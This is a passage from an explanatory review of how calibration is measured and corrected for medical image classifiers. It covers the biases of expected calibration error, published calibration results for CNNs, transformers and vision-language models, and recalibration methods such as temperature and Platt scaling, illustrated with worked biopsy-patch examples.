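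ECE values from test sets of different sizes are not comparable, because sampling noise inflates ECE more on smaller sets. A model tested on 300 scans will usually look worse than an equally well-calibrated one tested on 30,000. Even on the same test set, the overestimate depends on how each model's predictions are distributed, because observed frequencies vary more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that this difference can change how models rank.

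Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed that bias in the expected calibration error (ECE) can lead to a bad choice of method for correcting a model's probabilities. They compared three such methods on each of ten image networks, using smooth curves fitted to the data to judge which worked best. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same method as the curves for three of the ten networks. They also found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is less informative for models that are better calibrated.

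### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Opposite errors within a bin cancel in ECE, as they do in a reliability diagram, so the score can also be too low. Suppose a model gives 50 patients a 2% risk of cancer and another 50 a 14% risk, and four patients in each group have cancer. The true frequency is 8% in both groups. If one bin holds all 100 patients, the average prediction is also 8%, so the bin shows no calibration error. However, a 5% biopsy threshold would miss the four cancers in the first group.

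*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a model predicts 0.25 or 0.75 at random and the outcome is a coin flip. Every prediction is off by 0.25, but the ECE is 0 with a single bin. More data does not help, because binning can only lower the measured error, even with an unlimited sample.

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) quantifies the trade-off between errors cancelling out in wide bins and noise in narrow ones. When a calibration test looks for a small error of fixed size, the signal strength is proportional to the number of cases divided by the square root of the number of bins. With four times as many bins, detecting the same error therefore takes twice as many cases.

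### The same predictions, different scores

The ECE can depend heavily on where the bin edges fall. For example, a model might give 50 benign patches a malignancy probability of 0.499 and 50 malignant patches a probability of 0.501. With ten equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.499. With five bins, all 100 patches fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, where the average prediction and the observed frequency of malignancy are both 0.50, so the ECE is 0. Real models rarely behave like this, but a slight change in any prediction near an edge can make the ECE jump.

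The choice of which probability to score often matters more. The ECE of 0.096 for the 200 patches uses the probability of malignancy. The top-label ECE is only 0.05 because the errors partly cancel. Both numbers are correct, and a paper could call either one "ECE".

This happened on a larger scale in a study of stomach tissue. For *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) collected 5,036 digitised slides from five Korean hospitals, 1,674 of them malignant. They trained a model on four hospitals at a time and tested it on the fifth. Averaged over the five tests, the top-label ECE was 0.053, which looks good, but the model understated the probability of malignancy by 0.108 on average, about twice the ECE.

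Opposite errors on "normal" and "malignant" answers may have partly cancelled here too, and some of the 0.053 may be noise. The smallest hospital contributed 198 slides, and on a test set of that size even a calibrated model would typically have a top-label ECE of 0.03 or more.

Vanchhay and colleagues suggest that temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number, could reduce the understatement, though they did not try it. It may not be the right tool, because dividing the logits by a number above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. If the model understates malignancy at every score, this would reduce the understatement below 0.5 and worsen it above.

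### A useless model can score well

A model can most easily get a low ECE by giving every patient the prevalence (the overall frequency of the disease), as Model B did in the first section. If a model gave all 200 patches a 0.355 probability of malignancy, its ECE, MCE and reliability would be exactly 0. On 200 new patches from the same population, its ECE would average about 0.027 by chance, which is still lower than the 0.043 expected from a perfectly calibrated model that does separate the patches. Ranking models by ECE alone would therefore favour the model that gives every patch the same probability, even though it can't separate them.

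The Brier score penalizes a model that always predicts the prevalence, because such a model has no resolution. Its score equals the uncertainty, 0.229, compared with 0.161 for the example model. In the stomach study, a third of the slides were malignant, so always predicting the prevalence would score 0.222, and the model's 0.163 is about a quarter lower. A Brier score is hard to interpret without such a baseline. If 3% of skin lesions are melanomas, giving every lesion a probability of 0.03 gets a seemingly excellent score of 0.029.

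Rare diseases also make ECE look small. Lane gives the example of a model that predicts 0.001 where the true frequency is 0.01. The model understates the risk tenfold, but the gap is only 0.009.

A less obvious version of the trick uses two confidence values. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the confidence of every "malignant" answer with the rate at which such answers were right on validation data, and doing the same for "benign". Calibration scores improve, but all "malignant" answers now look equally certain.

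Of the 200 patches, 80 score above 0.5, and 54 of these are malignant. Of the other 120, 17 are malignant. Replacing every score in the first group with 0.675 and every score in the second with 0.142 lowers the ECE from 0.096 to 0. Resolution falls from 0.081 to 0.068, because patches with an 80% malignancy rate now have the same score as patches with a 50% rate. The Brier score stays at 0.161. A model that separates patients well but overstates their risk can therefore have the same Brier score as a cruder model with accurate frequencies, although recalibration could improve only the first.

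### Repairs and what they cost

Debiased estimators subtract an estimate of the error that sampling noise adds to the score. The method in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* treats each bin's observed frequency as the truth, adds simulated sampling error, measures how much the average gap grows, and subtracts that growth. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (2022) replaces the simulation with an integral, which is faster. For the 200 patches, the correction lowers the ECE by only 0.007, to 0.089. The correction is small because chance is about as likely to shrink a large gap as to widen it.

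The correction is too weak for a perfectly calibrated model. It treats gaps that arise by chance as real, so on average it removes only about 40% of the noise floor, lowering it from 0.043 to about 0.025. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* itself calls the method heuristic.

Squared gaps are easier to correct. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus a sampling variance, which can be estimated and subtracted. Subtracting it lowers the reliability of the 200 patches from 0.014 to 0.009. The corrected value can be negative when the model is well calibrated, and the correction does not recover errors that cancelled inside a bin.

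Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until the observed frequencies no longer rise from each bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins for which they did. This method agreed with the fitted curves on seven of the ten networks, against three for standard ECE. It did better than the debiased estimator on miscalibrated models and worse on calibrated ones, which makes it hard to choose between the two without already knowing whether a model is calibrated.

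They also found that equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width ones. The simulator paper found the opposite for its own noise floor and kept equal-width bins, so the better choice probably depends on how the predictions are spread.

Smoothed calibration errors use a fitted curve instead of bins. The integrated calibration index, which Fan and colleagues include in their software, is the average distance between each predicted probability and the curve's value at that probability. It doesn't jump at bin edges, but a curve that is too flexible fits the noise.

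Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, address the cause of the upward bias, which is that standard ECE uses the same outcomes to decide whether a bin's predictions are too high or too low and to measure the gap. Their method fits a correction on part of the data and uses it to guess whether each remaining prediction is too high or too low. It scores each of these cases as prediction minus outcome if the guess is "too high" and as outcome minus prediction if the guess is "too low". The average over all these cases equals the true error if every guess is right, and wrong guesses lower it.

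On average, the estimate therefore does not exceed the true error. In tests where the true error was known, it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems. However, a low value can mean either good calibration or too few cases to learn the direction of the errors. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

A cumulative error is the greatest distance from zero on the previous section's bin-free plot of summed differences. For the 200 patches it is 0.080. That distance occurs at the right-hand end of the plot, where it equals the model's average overstatement of risk, and it does not show that the worst gap was near 0.70.

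Hypothesis tests assess whether chance could explain the miscalibration. Spiegelhalter's 1986 test compares the Brier score with the score expected if every predicted probability were correct. For the 200 patches, the expected score is 0.119 and the actual score is 0.161, a difference of 3.05 standard errors (p = 0.002). The test cannot detect errors in predictions of exactly 0.5, because their squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome.

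The Hosmer–Lemeshow test adds up the squared difference between observed and expected positives in each bin, divided by its variance. The total for the patches is 31.2, far above the 5% cut-off of 11.1 for five bins. That cut-off assumes five degrees of freedom, one per bin, which is correct for data the model has not seen, while the version for training data uses two fewer. Fan and colleagues warn that people often overlook the difference, and their software uses the smaller number by default. With five bins, using the smaller number on unseen data would reject a perfectly calibrated model about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

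A test works best next to an estimate of the error's size, and *T-Cal* (2022) prints both for networks trained on everyday photographs.

Proper scoring rules avoid binning, but they mix calibration with discrimination. Vaicenavicius and colleagues add that different scoring rules can rank the same models differently. Researchers have not agreed on which of these fixes is best, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) concludes that it is unclear how to pick the best estimator for a finite dataset.

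### What a careful report contains

*Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues, 2023) recommends reading several scores together because each one misses something. A short table for the 200 patches would cover most of the problems above.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases | 200 patches from 200 patients, 71 malignant |
| Probability assessed | Malignancy, not top-label confidence |
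| Malignant patches, predicted and observed | 87 and 71 |
| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.096 |
| ECE, five equal-count bins | 0.097 |
| Average ECE of a calibrated model with the same predictions | 0.043 |
| Largest gap | 0.20, near a prediction of 0.70 (20 patches) |
| Brier score | 0.161, against 0.229 for always predicting the prevalence |
| AUROC | About 0.83 |

A study should show the reliability diagram and its histogram beside the table, with confidence intervals on both the scores and the diagram's points. If patients contribute several images each, the intervals should come from resampling whole patients. For a model with three or more classes, the table should include calibration rows for each clinically important class. If the study covers several hospitals or patient groups, it should repeat these rows for each group large enough to give a usable estimate.

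A report should also give the calibration error near the probability at which doctors would act. Patches scored above 0.8 contribute 0.038 of the example's ECE of 0.096, the largest share of any bin. But if the threshold for further tests were 5%, correcting their scores would not change any decisions. The bin below 0.2 contributes 0.008, and it is the only one with patches on both sides of that threshold. Its gap is small, but the 95% interval for its true risk runs from 0.05 to 0.19.

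## What have these tools shown about medical image classifiers?

Medical image classifiers are often miscalibrated, some overconfident and others underconfident. The best-known result, that deep networks are overconfident, came from everyday photographs, and some newer networks are underconfident on them. On medical images, calibration also depends on how developers trained the network, how many images they had, and how they combined several images of one patient.

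### Photographs: from overconfidence to underconfidence

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident, but the models that Minderer and colleagues tested in 2021 were better calibrated. The later models included Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Older networks such as ResNet are convolutional, so they slide small filters across the image. If this trend had continued, miscalibration might have faded as networks improved.

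*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly and had a top-label ECE of 0.094. The Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. The reliability diagrams showed that the newer networks were underconfident. If nearly all of ConvNeXt's calibration error was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.77.

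Hekler and colleagues suggest that cautious predictions are often preferable in medicine, but whether they are depends on the decision. With two classes, underconfidence moves every probability towards 50%. A patient with a 2% risk of cancer might get a prediction of 10%, which leads to a needless biopsy if the threshold is 5%. A patient with a 95% risk might get a prediction of 85%, which could delay a treatment that doctors start only above 90%.

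The researchers then tested the networks on photographs damaged by 19 types of corruption, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. As the damage got worse, all the networks made more mistakes, but ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. The likely reason is that damage lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence. For example, if a network is 77% confident and 86% accurate on clean photographs, but 70% confident and 70% accurate on blurred ones, its calibration error disappears because its accuracy has dropped to match its confidence.

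The same thing happened with undamaged photographs that other researchers collected later, following ImageNet's original procedure. The newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

Correcting the models' underconfidence on clean photographs removes the accidental protection it gave them on damaged ones. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on clean photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, it raised the ECE on badly damaged photographs, by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and 0.034 at the fifth.

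Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer networks are underconfident. Possible causes include the networks' design, the large collections of photographs they were trained on, and the techniques used to discourage overfitting. Separating these causes would require training many large networks.

### The same networks on medical images

Hekler and colleagues also adapted four of these designs to medical images. They used 780 breast ultrasound images, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, 109,309 retinal scans and more than 5,000 chest X-rays of children, some with pneumonia. They started each network from its ImageNet weights and trained it further on the medical images.

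The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. On ImageNet, by contrast, the Vision Transformer had a much lower ECE than ConvNeXt. Hekler and colleagues think convolution suits medical images because it picks out local texture and edges, but they did not test this explanation.

Hekler and colleagues repeated the corruption test on the skin photographs, with 15 types of damage, including black corners and stray characters. This time, calibration error rose along with classification error for every network. BEiT's results worsened least, and ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE. They conclude that the newer networks' resilience on ImageNet came from their extensive training on similar photographs, not from their design.

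The paper reports the size of the medical networks' calibration errors but not whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident. In the corruption test, ECE rose as the images were degraded. An underconfident network's ECE should fall at first, because its accuracy drops toward its confidence, so the rise suggests that the networks were not very underconfident on skin images.

They recommend using ConvNeXt and correcting its probabilities with temperature scaling. The evidence for preferring a convolutional network is consistent across four kinds of image, but it comes from only two networks of each type, and the corruption test used only skin images.

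The breast ultrasound result is also likely to be noisy. If a calibrated model had a confidence of 0.85 on every image, its ECE with the 15 bins that Hekler and colleagues used would average about 0.04 if all 780 images were in the test set, and about 0.09 if only a fifth were. Only large differences between networks on this dataset would therefore mean much. The advice is a reasonable starting point, but developers still need to measure calibration on the images the model will be used on.

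### How training changes calibration

Sambyal and colleagues kept the design family fixed and varied the training. They used three convolutional networks, with 11, 23 and 66 million parameters, and trained each in three ways:

- from random weights
- from ImageNet weights
- from ImageNet weights, with an additional task

In the additional task, the researchers turned each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network had to identify the rotation as well as the diagnosis. The task needs no extra labels from doctors, because the rotation applied to each image serves as its label.

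They tested the networks on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, small patches of lymph node tissue that might contain tumour, and chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. For the retinal and lymph node images, they trained on sets of 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images and tested on 2,000.

Starting from ImageNet weights made the networks more accurate. On the retinal images, adding the rotation task lowered calibration error on every measure and for every network, with similar or better accuracy. The difference was greatest for the largest network. The rotation task also helped on the lymph node patches, but less.

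Training from random weights sometimes gave the lowest calibration error of all, but with much lower accuracy.

On the retinal images, starting from ImageNet weights generally improved the Brier score, which rewards discrimination as well as calibration, but its effect on ECE was mixed.

The chest X-ray results are too noisy to rank the three methods. The collection has only 317 images, and a fifth of them, about 63, were used for testing. A calibrated network that gave all 63 a confidence of 0.9 would still have an average ECE of 0.03 by chance. For the larger networks, ImageNet weights alone did best on ECE, while the rotation task did best on ACE.

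Sambyal and colleagues also tried to explain why the rotation task helps. They measured how similar the activity was between a network's layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the largest network and 10,000 retinal images, the average similarity was 0.87 with the rotation task and 0.81 without it. For lymph node patches, where the calibration gap was smaller, it was 0.71 with and without the task. They suggest that the similar layers reflect a form of regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training images too closely. This is a correlation across a few networks, and they describe the similarity differences as not very significant.

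Reducing overconfidence does not always improve calibration. When the rotation task was replaced with one in which the network had to reconstruct the image, a score that counts only overconfident bins was very low, but ECE was high. The paper suggests that the networks may have become underconfident, but calls that conclusion premature.

### Few images and rare diseases

Medical datasets are usually much smaller than collections of photographs, and the disease is often rare. In *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) compare ImageNet, which has over a million images, with a large lung cancer screening trial that had only about 1,000 cancers among more than 23,000 patients who had CT scans.

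Class imbalance reduced accuracy and worsened calibration in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With equal numbers of training images per category, a network had an accuracy of 93.3% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.036. With the rarest category cut to 1% of the size of the most common, accuracy fell to 72.9% and ECE rose to 0.202. The test set still had equal numbers in each category, so some of this error came from the mismatch between training and testing.

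Next, they tried the focal loss, which reduces overconfidence by giving easy images less weight in training. It multiplies each image's log loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. On the balanced photographs, the focal loss lowered ECE from 0.036 to 0.012. On lung scans from 5,344 high-risk patients, 606 of whom had cancer, it raised ECE from 0.017 to 0.162, although accuracy rose slightly from 90.7% to 91.5%.

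A likely explanation is that the focal loss, unlike log loss, is not lowest at the true probability. For a patient with a 2% risk of cancer, it is lowest at a prediction of about 0.19, and for a patient with a 10% risk, at about 0.31. On photographs, this shift towards 0.5 offsets the network's overconfidence. The lung network was already well calibrated, so it had little overconfidence to offset.

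Gao and colleagues saw the same problem on a balanced set of photographs. The focal loss and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, each improved calibration alone, but combining them made the network underconfident, with an ECE of 0.279.

Class-weighted training can cause an even larger distortion. Developers often make each mistake on a rare disease count more, so that the network doesn't simply learn to answer "benign". Suppose a patient's true risk is p, the network's prediction is q, and each positive case counts w times. The expected loss is

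−[w × p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)],

and it is lowest when

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p).

The weighting therefore multiplies the odds by w. If 3% of skin lesions are melanomas, balancing the classes takes a weight of 97/3, or about 32. A lesion with a 1% risk then gets a predicted probability of 0.25, one with a 3% risk gets 0.50, and one with a 10% risk gets 0.78. A dermatologist who removes every lesion above 0.05 would remove some with a risk as low as about 1 in 600. Showing the network each melanoma 32 times as often has the same effect.

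The weighting leaves the order of the lesions unchanged, so the problem does not show up in AUROC. The network's top-label confidence would be too high when it predicts "melanoma" and too low when it predicts "benign".

Something similar may have happened in a 2024 study of polyps, small growths in the bowel. In *Evaluating Confidence Calibration in Endoscopic Diagnosis Models*, Dehghani, Thijssen and colleagues trained networks to separate benign polyps from pre-malignant ones on two Dutch image sets. In one set, 83% of the polyps were pre-malignant, so the researchers used weighted sampling to correct for the imbalance. If the sampling fully balanced the classes, a network would give a probability of 0.5 to a polyp that had an 83% chance of being pre-malignant.

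The networks' ECE was 0.109 on one set and 0.104 on the other, and temperature scaling lowered these only to 0.092 and 0.083. This would be expected if the probabilities were shifted in one direction, because temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5.

The best method within each dataset was variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions from many random draws. It lowered ECE to 0.056 and 0.077, but AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.83 on the first set and from 0.78 to 0.76 on the second. It also takes longer, since Dehghani and colleagues ran the network 30 times per image. When they trained it on the first set and tested it on the second, its ECE was 0.152. (The unmodified network's results for the two cross-dataset tests appear to be swapped in the paper, but 0.152 is worse than both of them.)

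### Combining several images of one patient

Doctors usually take several images of a patient, but the biopsy gives one diagnosis, so a classifier has to combine the images into one probability. How it combines them can affect calibration more than accuracy. Geysels, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested this on 8,824 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 1,457 patients at 11 centres. The tumour was malignant in 37% of the patients.

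The researchers compared six methods. Two give each image a probability and combine the probabilities. The other four combine the images' features, the lists of numbers the network computes from each image, and then produce a single probability for the patient. Two of these four use attention, a learned weighting that lets some images count more than others. The table gives the results without recalibration for patients held out of training.

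| How the images are combined | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the image probabilities | 0.905 | 0.033 |
| Highest image probability | 0.904 | 0.172 |
| Average of the features | 0.893 | 0.069 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.895 | 0.036 |
| Attention | 0.906 | 0.087 |
| Attention, with less weight on uncertain images | 0.908 | 0.093 |

Taking the highest probability among a patient's images ranks patients almost as well as taking the average, but it overestimates their risk. If a patient with a benign tumour has six images with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.20 and the highest is 0.40. The more images a patient has, the more likely one is to have a high score by chance.

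The methods that combine features pushed probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although taking the maximum of each feature did so less than the others. Averaging probabilities tends to pull them away from 0 and 1, because an average is never more extreme than the most extreme image's probability, and this may offset some of the network's overconfidence.

In Geysels and colleagues' results, attention worsened calibration with little gain in discrimination, although they describe a trade-off between the two. The best attention method and the simple average had almost the same 95% intervals for AUROC (0.892 to 0.922 and 0.889 to 0.920), but the ECE was nearly three times as high with attention. The simple average's ECE was close to the value of about 0.02 that a calibrated model would have on this many patients with ten equal-count bins. The simple average also had the lowest ECE in a second experiment,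 in which the researchers tested each model on centres they had left out of training. It scored 0.020, compared with 0.086 to 0.144 for the other methods.

### Breast cancer detectors

In *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* (September 2026), Nayak and Panicker trained five networks on each of three public collections, which together covered several kinds of breast image. They measured calibration by calculating the ECE for the probability of malignancy, using ten equal-width bins.

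| Images | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope images of breast tumours | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| Patches of breast tissue slides | 0.018 | 0.063 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.053 | 0.082 |

The ultrasound networks look the worst calibrated, but their dataset is also the smallest. It contains the same 780 images that Hekler and colleagues used, with 234 in the test set. A calibrated model would typically have an ECE of 0.04 to 0.05 on a test set of that size, so the best of the five networks may not be miscalibrated. Nayak and Panicker warn that the small sample makes the ultrasound estimates more variable.

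The low errors on tissue images also call for caution. The 7,909 microscope images came from only 82 patients, so the test contained far fewer independent cases than images. Nayak and Panicker kept each patient's images on one side of the split for their accuracy results, but for calibration they mention only a split that preserved class proportions. If some patients had images on both sides, the ECE would be too low.

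For the calibration tests, Nayak and Panicker used a shorter training schedule and, in four of the five networks, trained only the last layer. The ECE values therefore do not apply to the networks behind the study's best accuracy figures, which reach 97.9%. Nayak and Panicker caution that the calibration results are useful only for comparing designs. Even that comparison is unstable, because ResNet50 had the lowest ECE on microscope images but the second highest on tissue patches.

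### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, also show the overconfidence found in earlier work. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that every general-purpose open model it covers had higher average confidence than accuracy on three sets of questions about medical images, and that larger models were no better than smaller ones.

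*Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an audit of six vision-language models on brain MRI, found poor calibration, and the most accurate model was the most overconfident on its errors. Adapting models to medicine was associated with better tumour detection, but their stated confidence was no more reliable. Confidence on errors matters to doctors, who have to catch those errors, but it is a different measure from calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.90.

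### How often do imaging papers report calibration?

Reviewers have counted how often studies report calibration, but only in narrow areas, and the rates are low. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, a 2026 review of models that use numerical features extracted from scans, cites two earlier counts. Among studies that predicted whether a throat cancer was linked to the human papillomavirus, 5% reported calibration statistics and 89% reported discrimination. Among studies that predicted a genetic marker in brain tumours from MRI, 8% reported calibration and all reported AUROC or accuracy.

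*CT-Based Peritumoral and Perirenal Fat Radiomics in Renal Cell Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of 25 kidney cancer studies, found that ten showed a calibration curve and three gave a calibration statistic. None gave a result that the reviewers could combine across studies, such as the ratio of observed to expected cases. *Artificial-Intelligence-Based Radiologic, Histopathologic, and Molecular Models*, a review of AI for salivary gland tumours, found that only one of its included studies gave quantitative calibration results.

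These counts cover a few cancers and mostly one type of model, so they cannot give a rate for medical imaging as a whole. Only a few teams in these areas published calibration checks, and their models may not be typical, so the evidence on whether classifiers there tend to be overconfident or underconfident is limited.

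## How are miscalibrated probabilities corrected?

Recalibration leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a small function that turns each of its probabilities into a corrected one. Developers fit this function on labelled cases held out from training, because a confidence of 0.99 can look justified on the training images even if it is far too high for new patients. The four most common methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression.

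### Scaling the logits

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same number, T:

q = σ(z / T)

Here q is the corrected probability. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, which suits an overconfident model, and a T below 1 moves them away from 0.5. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. Setting T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so odds of 81 to 1 become 9 to 1 and a probability of 0.988 becomes 0.90.

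Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017 as a simpler form of Platt scaling, which John Platt had proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier. Platt scaling fits two numbers:

q = σ(a × z + b)

The slope a multiplies the logits, as 1/T does in temperature scaling. The intercept b shifts every logit by the same amount, which multiplies all the odds by e^b, so it can correct a model that overstates risk throughout. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

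### Replacing probabilities with observed frequencies

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed histogram binning in 2001 and isotonic regression for classifiers in 2002. Histogram binning sorts the held-out cases into bins, as for a reliability diagram, and replaces every probability in a bin with the fraction of cases in that bin that were positive. Isotonic regression corrects probabilities using the curve from the CORP diagram, a curve that never goes down.

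Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the cases in the right order, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). In the earlier eight-patch example, the two patches with the highest predictions were both malignant, so isotonic regression would give a probability of 1 to every future patch scored at 0.8 or above. A single benign patch among them would make the log loss infinite.

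If each of the 200 biopsy patches from the earlier sections takes its bin's average prediction, the best temperature is 1.44, and the best Platt fit has a = 0.68 and b = −0.62.

| Patches | Original probability | Observed frequency | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
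| 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Temperature scaling improves the log loss slightly, from 0.517 to 0.495, but the ECE stays at 0.096. This model mainly overstates risk, so temperature scaling moves its highest predictions closer to the observed frequencies and its lowest ones further away. Platt scaling roughly halves all the predicted odds and lowers the ECE to about 0.01. Histogram binning lowers it to 0, and isotonic regression would give the same results here because the observed frequencies already rise from bin to bin.

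These scores make the correction look better than it is because they come from the patches used to fit it. On 200 new patches from the same population, the model corrected by histogram binning would have an ECE of about 0.07, compared with about 0.05 for a perfectly calibrated model. Developers therefore need a third set of cases, used for neither training nor fitting, to measure how well the correction works.

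### Effects on ranking and decisions

| Method | What is fitted | Order of patients, two classes | Answer at a 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Unchanged if a is positive | Can change |
| Isotonic regression | A curve that never falls | Creates ties | Can change |
| Histogram binning | One frequency per bin | Creates ties, can reverse order | Can change |

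In the example, Platt scaling moves the 20 patches scored at 0.70 to 0.49, so a program that reports the more likely class would switch from "malignant" to "benign" on all of them. Temperature scaling never changes which class is more likely, which is why papers often say that it preserves accuracy. But it changes decisions at other thresholds. With T = 1.44, every patch that scored above 0.014 ends up above 0.05, so a doctor who uses a 5% threshold would follow up many more patients.

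With three or more classes, temperature scaling keeps each patient's most probable class the same but can change how patients rank by their probability of a given class. Suppose one patient has a 0.40 probability of melanoma and 0.30 for each of two other diagnoses, and another has 0.38 for melanoma, 0.61 for a mole and 0.01 for the third diagnosis. With T = 2, the melanoma probabilities become 0.37 and 0.41, so the second patient now ranks higher for melanoma.

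### How many held-out cases?

Correction methods that fit more parameters need more labelled cases. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured this on a general decision model, not an image classifier, with its answers grouped by type of decision. To bring the average ECE below 65% of its published value, temperature scaling needed 10 labelled items per group, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80.

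Temperature scaling soon stopped improving as groups grew. Its average ECE was 0.089 with 10 items per group and 0.078 with 320, while Platt scaling reached 0.046 with 320. Very small groups also gave unstable results. In a group of 25 items, the fitted temperature varied by 29% depending on which items were used to fit it, compared with 3% in a large group.

Histogram binning needs about 385 cases in a single bin to estimate a frequency near 0.50 to within 0.05. For a rare disease, the number of positive cases limits how precise the correction can be. If Platt scaling is fitted to 1,000 held-out lesions that include 30 melanomas, its intercept has a standard error of at least 0.18, so the corrected odds of melanoma could easily be 1.4 times too high or too low.

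### The renal biopsy study

*Confidence Calibration for Deep Renal Biopsy Immunofluorescence Image Classification* (Pollastri, Maroñas et al., 2021) reports an early test of temperature scaling and Platt scaling on medical images. Pathologists diagnose some kidney diseases by adding fluorescent antibodies to a biopsy and looking at where they collect in a glomerulus, one of the kidney's filtering units. The study used 10,979 such images, of which 2,104 showed a mesangial pattern and 3,249 a parietal one. An image could show both patterns or neither, so the researchers treated each pattern as a separate yes-or-no question.

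For each question, they trained 13 network configurations on 9,479 images, fitted the corrections on 500 and tested on 1,000. They used eight network designs and trained five of them both with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The labels came from medical reports based on several glomeruli per patient, so some are probably wrong for individual images.

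DenseNet-121 without dropout, one of the 13 networks, had an ECE of 0.132 on the mesangial pattern. Temperature scaling cut it to 0.023, about what a perfectly calibrated network would score by chance on 1,000 images if the calculation used ten equal-width bins. Across both patterns, temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 25 of the 26 tests. In the other, the ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.023.

The paper prints the confidence for 12 images before and after scaling, which is enough to work out T. On one image, the network was 0.992 confident that the pattern was absent, although it was present. After scaling, its confidence was 0.830. The logits are

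ln(0.992 / 0.008) = 4.82 before scaling

ln(0.830 / 0.170) = 1.59 after scaling

and dividing one by the other gives a T of about 3.04. A less extreme pair, 0.711 and 0.572, has logits of 0.900 and 0.290 and gives 3.10. The small difference is consistent with rounding, since a confidence of 0.992 could stand for anything up to 0.9925. Ten of the 12 pairs fit a T of about 3.1, so the network's logits were roughly three times too large. The other two pairs (0.999 to 0.965 and 0.964 to 0.774) do not fit any single temperature shared with the rest and may be misprints.

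The correction did not make the network right about that image. It was still 83% confident in a wrong answer.

Platt scaling did worse. For the same network, it lowered the ECE only to 0.050, and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.5%. Recall, the share of images with the pattern that the network detected, fell from 70.9% to 52.3%. The "AUC" that Pollastri and colleagues report also fell, from 79.0 to 72.5. Both values equal the average of recall and specificity (the share of images without the pattern that the network correctly cleared), so they measure performance at one threshold rather than ranking ability. The drop shows that Platt scaling had in effect moved the threshold.

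Judging from the paper's numbers, a likely reason is that the fitting and test sets had different proportions of positive images. The 500 fitting images kept the natural proportion of the mesangial pattern, about 19%. The researchers deliberately put more positive images in the test set, and the reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 375 of its 1,000 images, or 37%, were positive.

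The training loss also gave positive images extra weight, in inverse proportion to their number, which tends to produce probabilities suited to an even mix of positives and negatives. The Platt intercept had to lower every logit to match the 19% of positives in the data used to fit it, and it lowered them too far for a test set with 37% positives. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so the mismatch could not shift all its logits in one direction.

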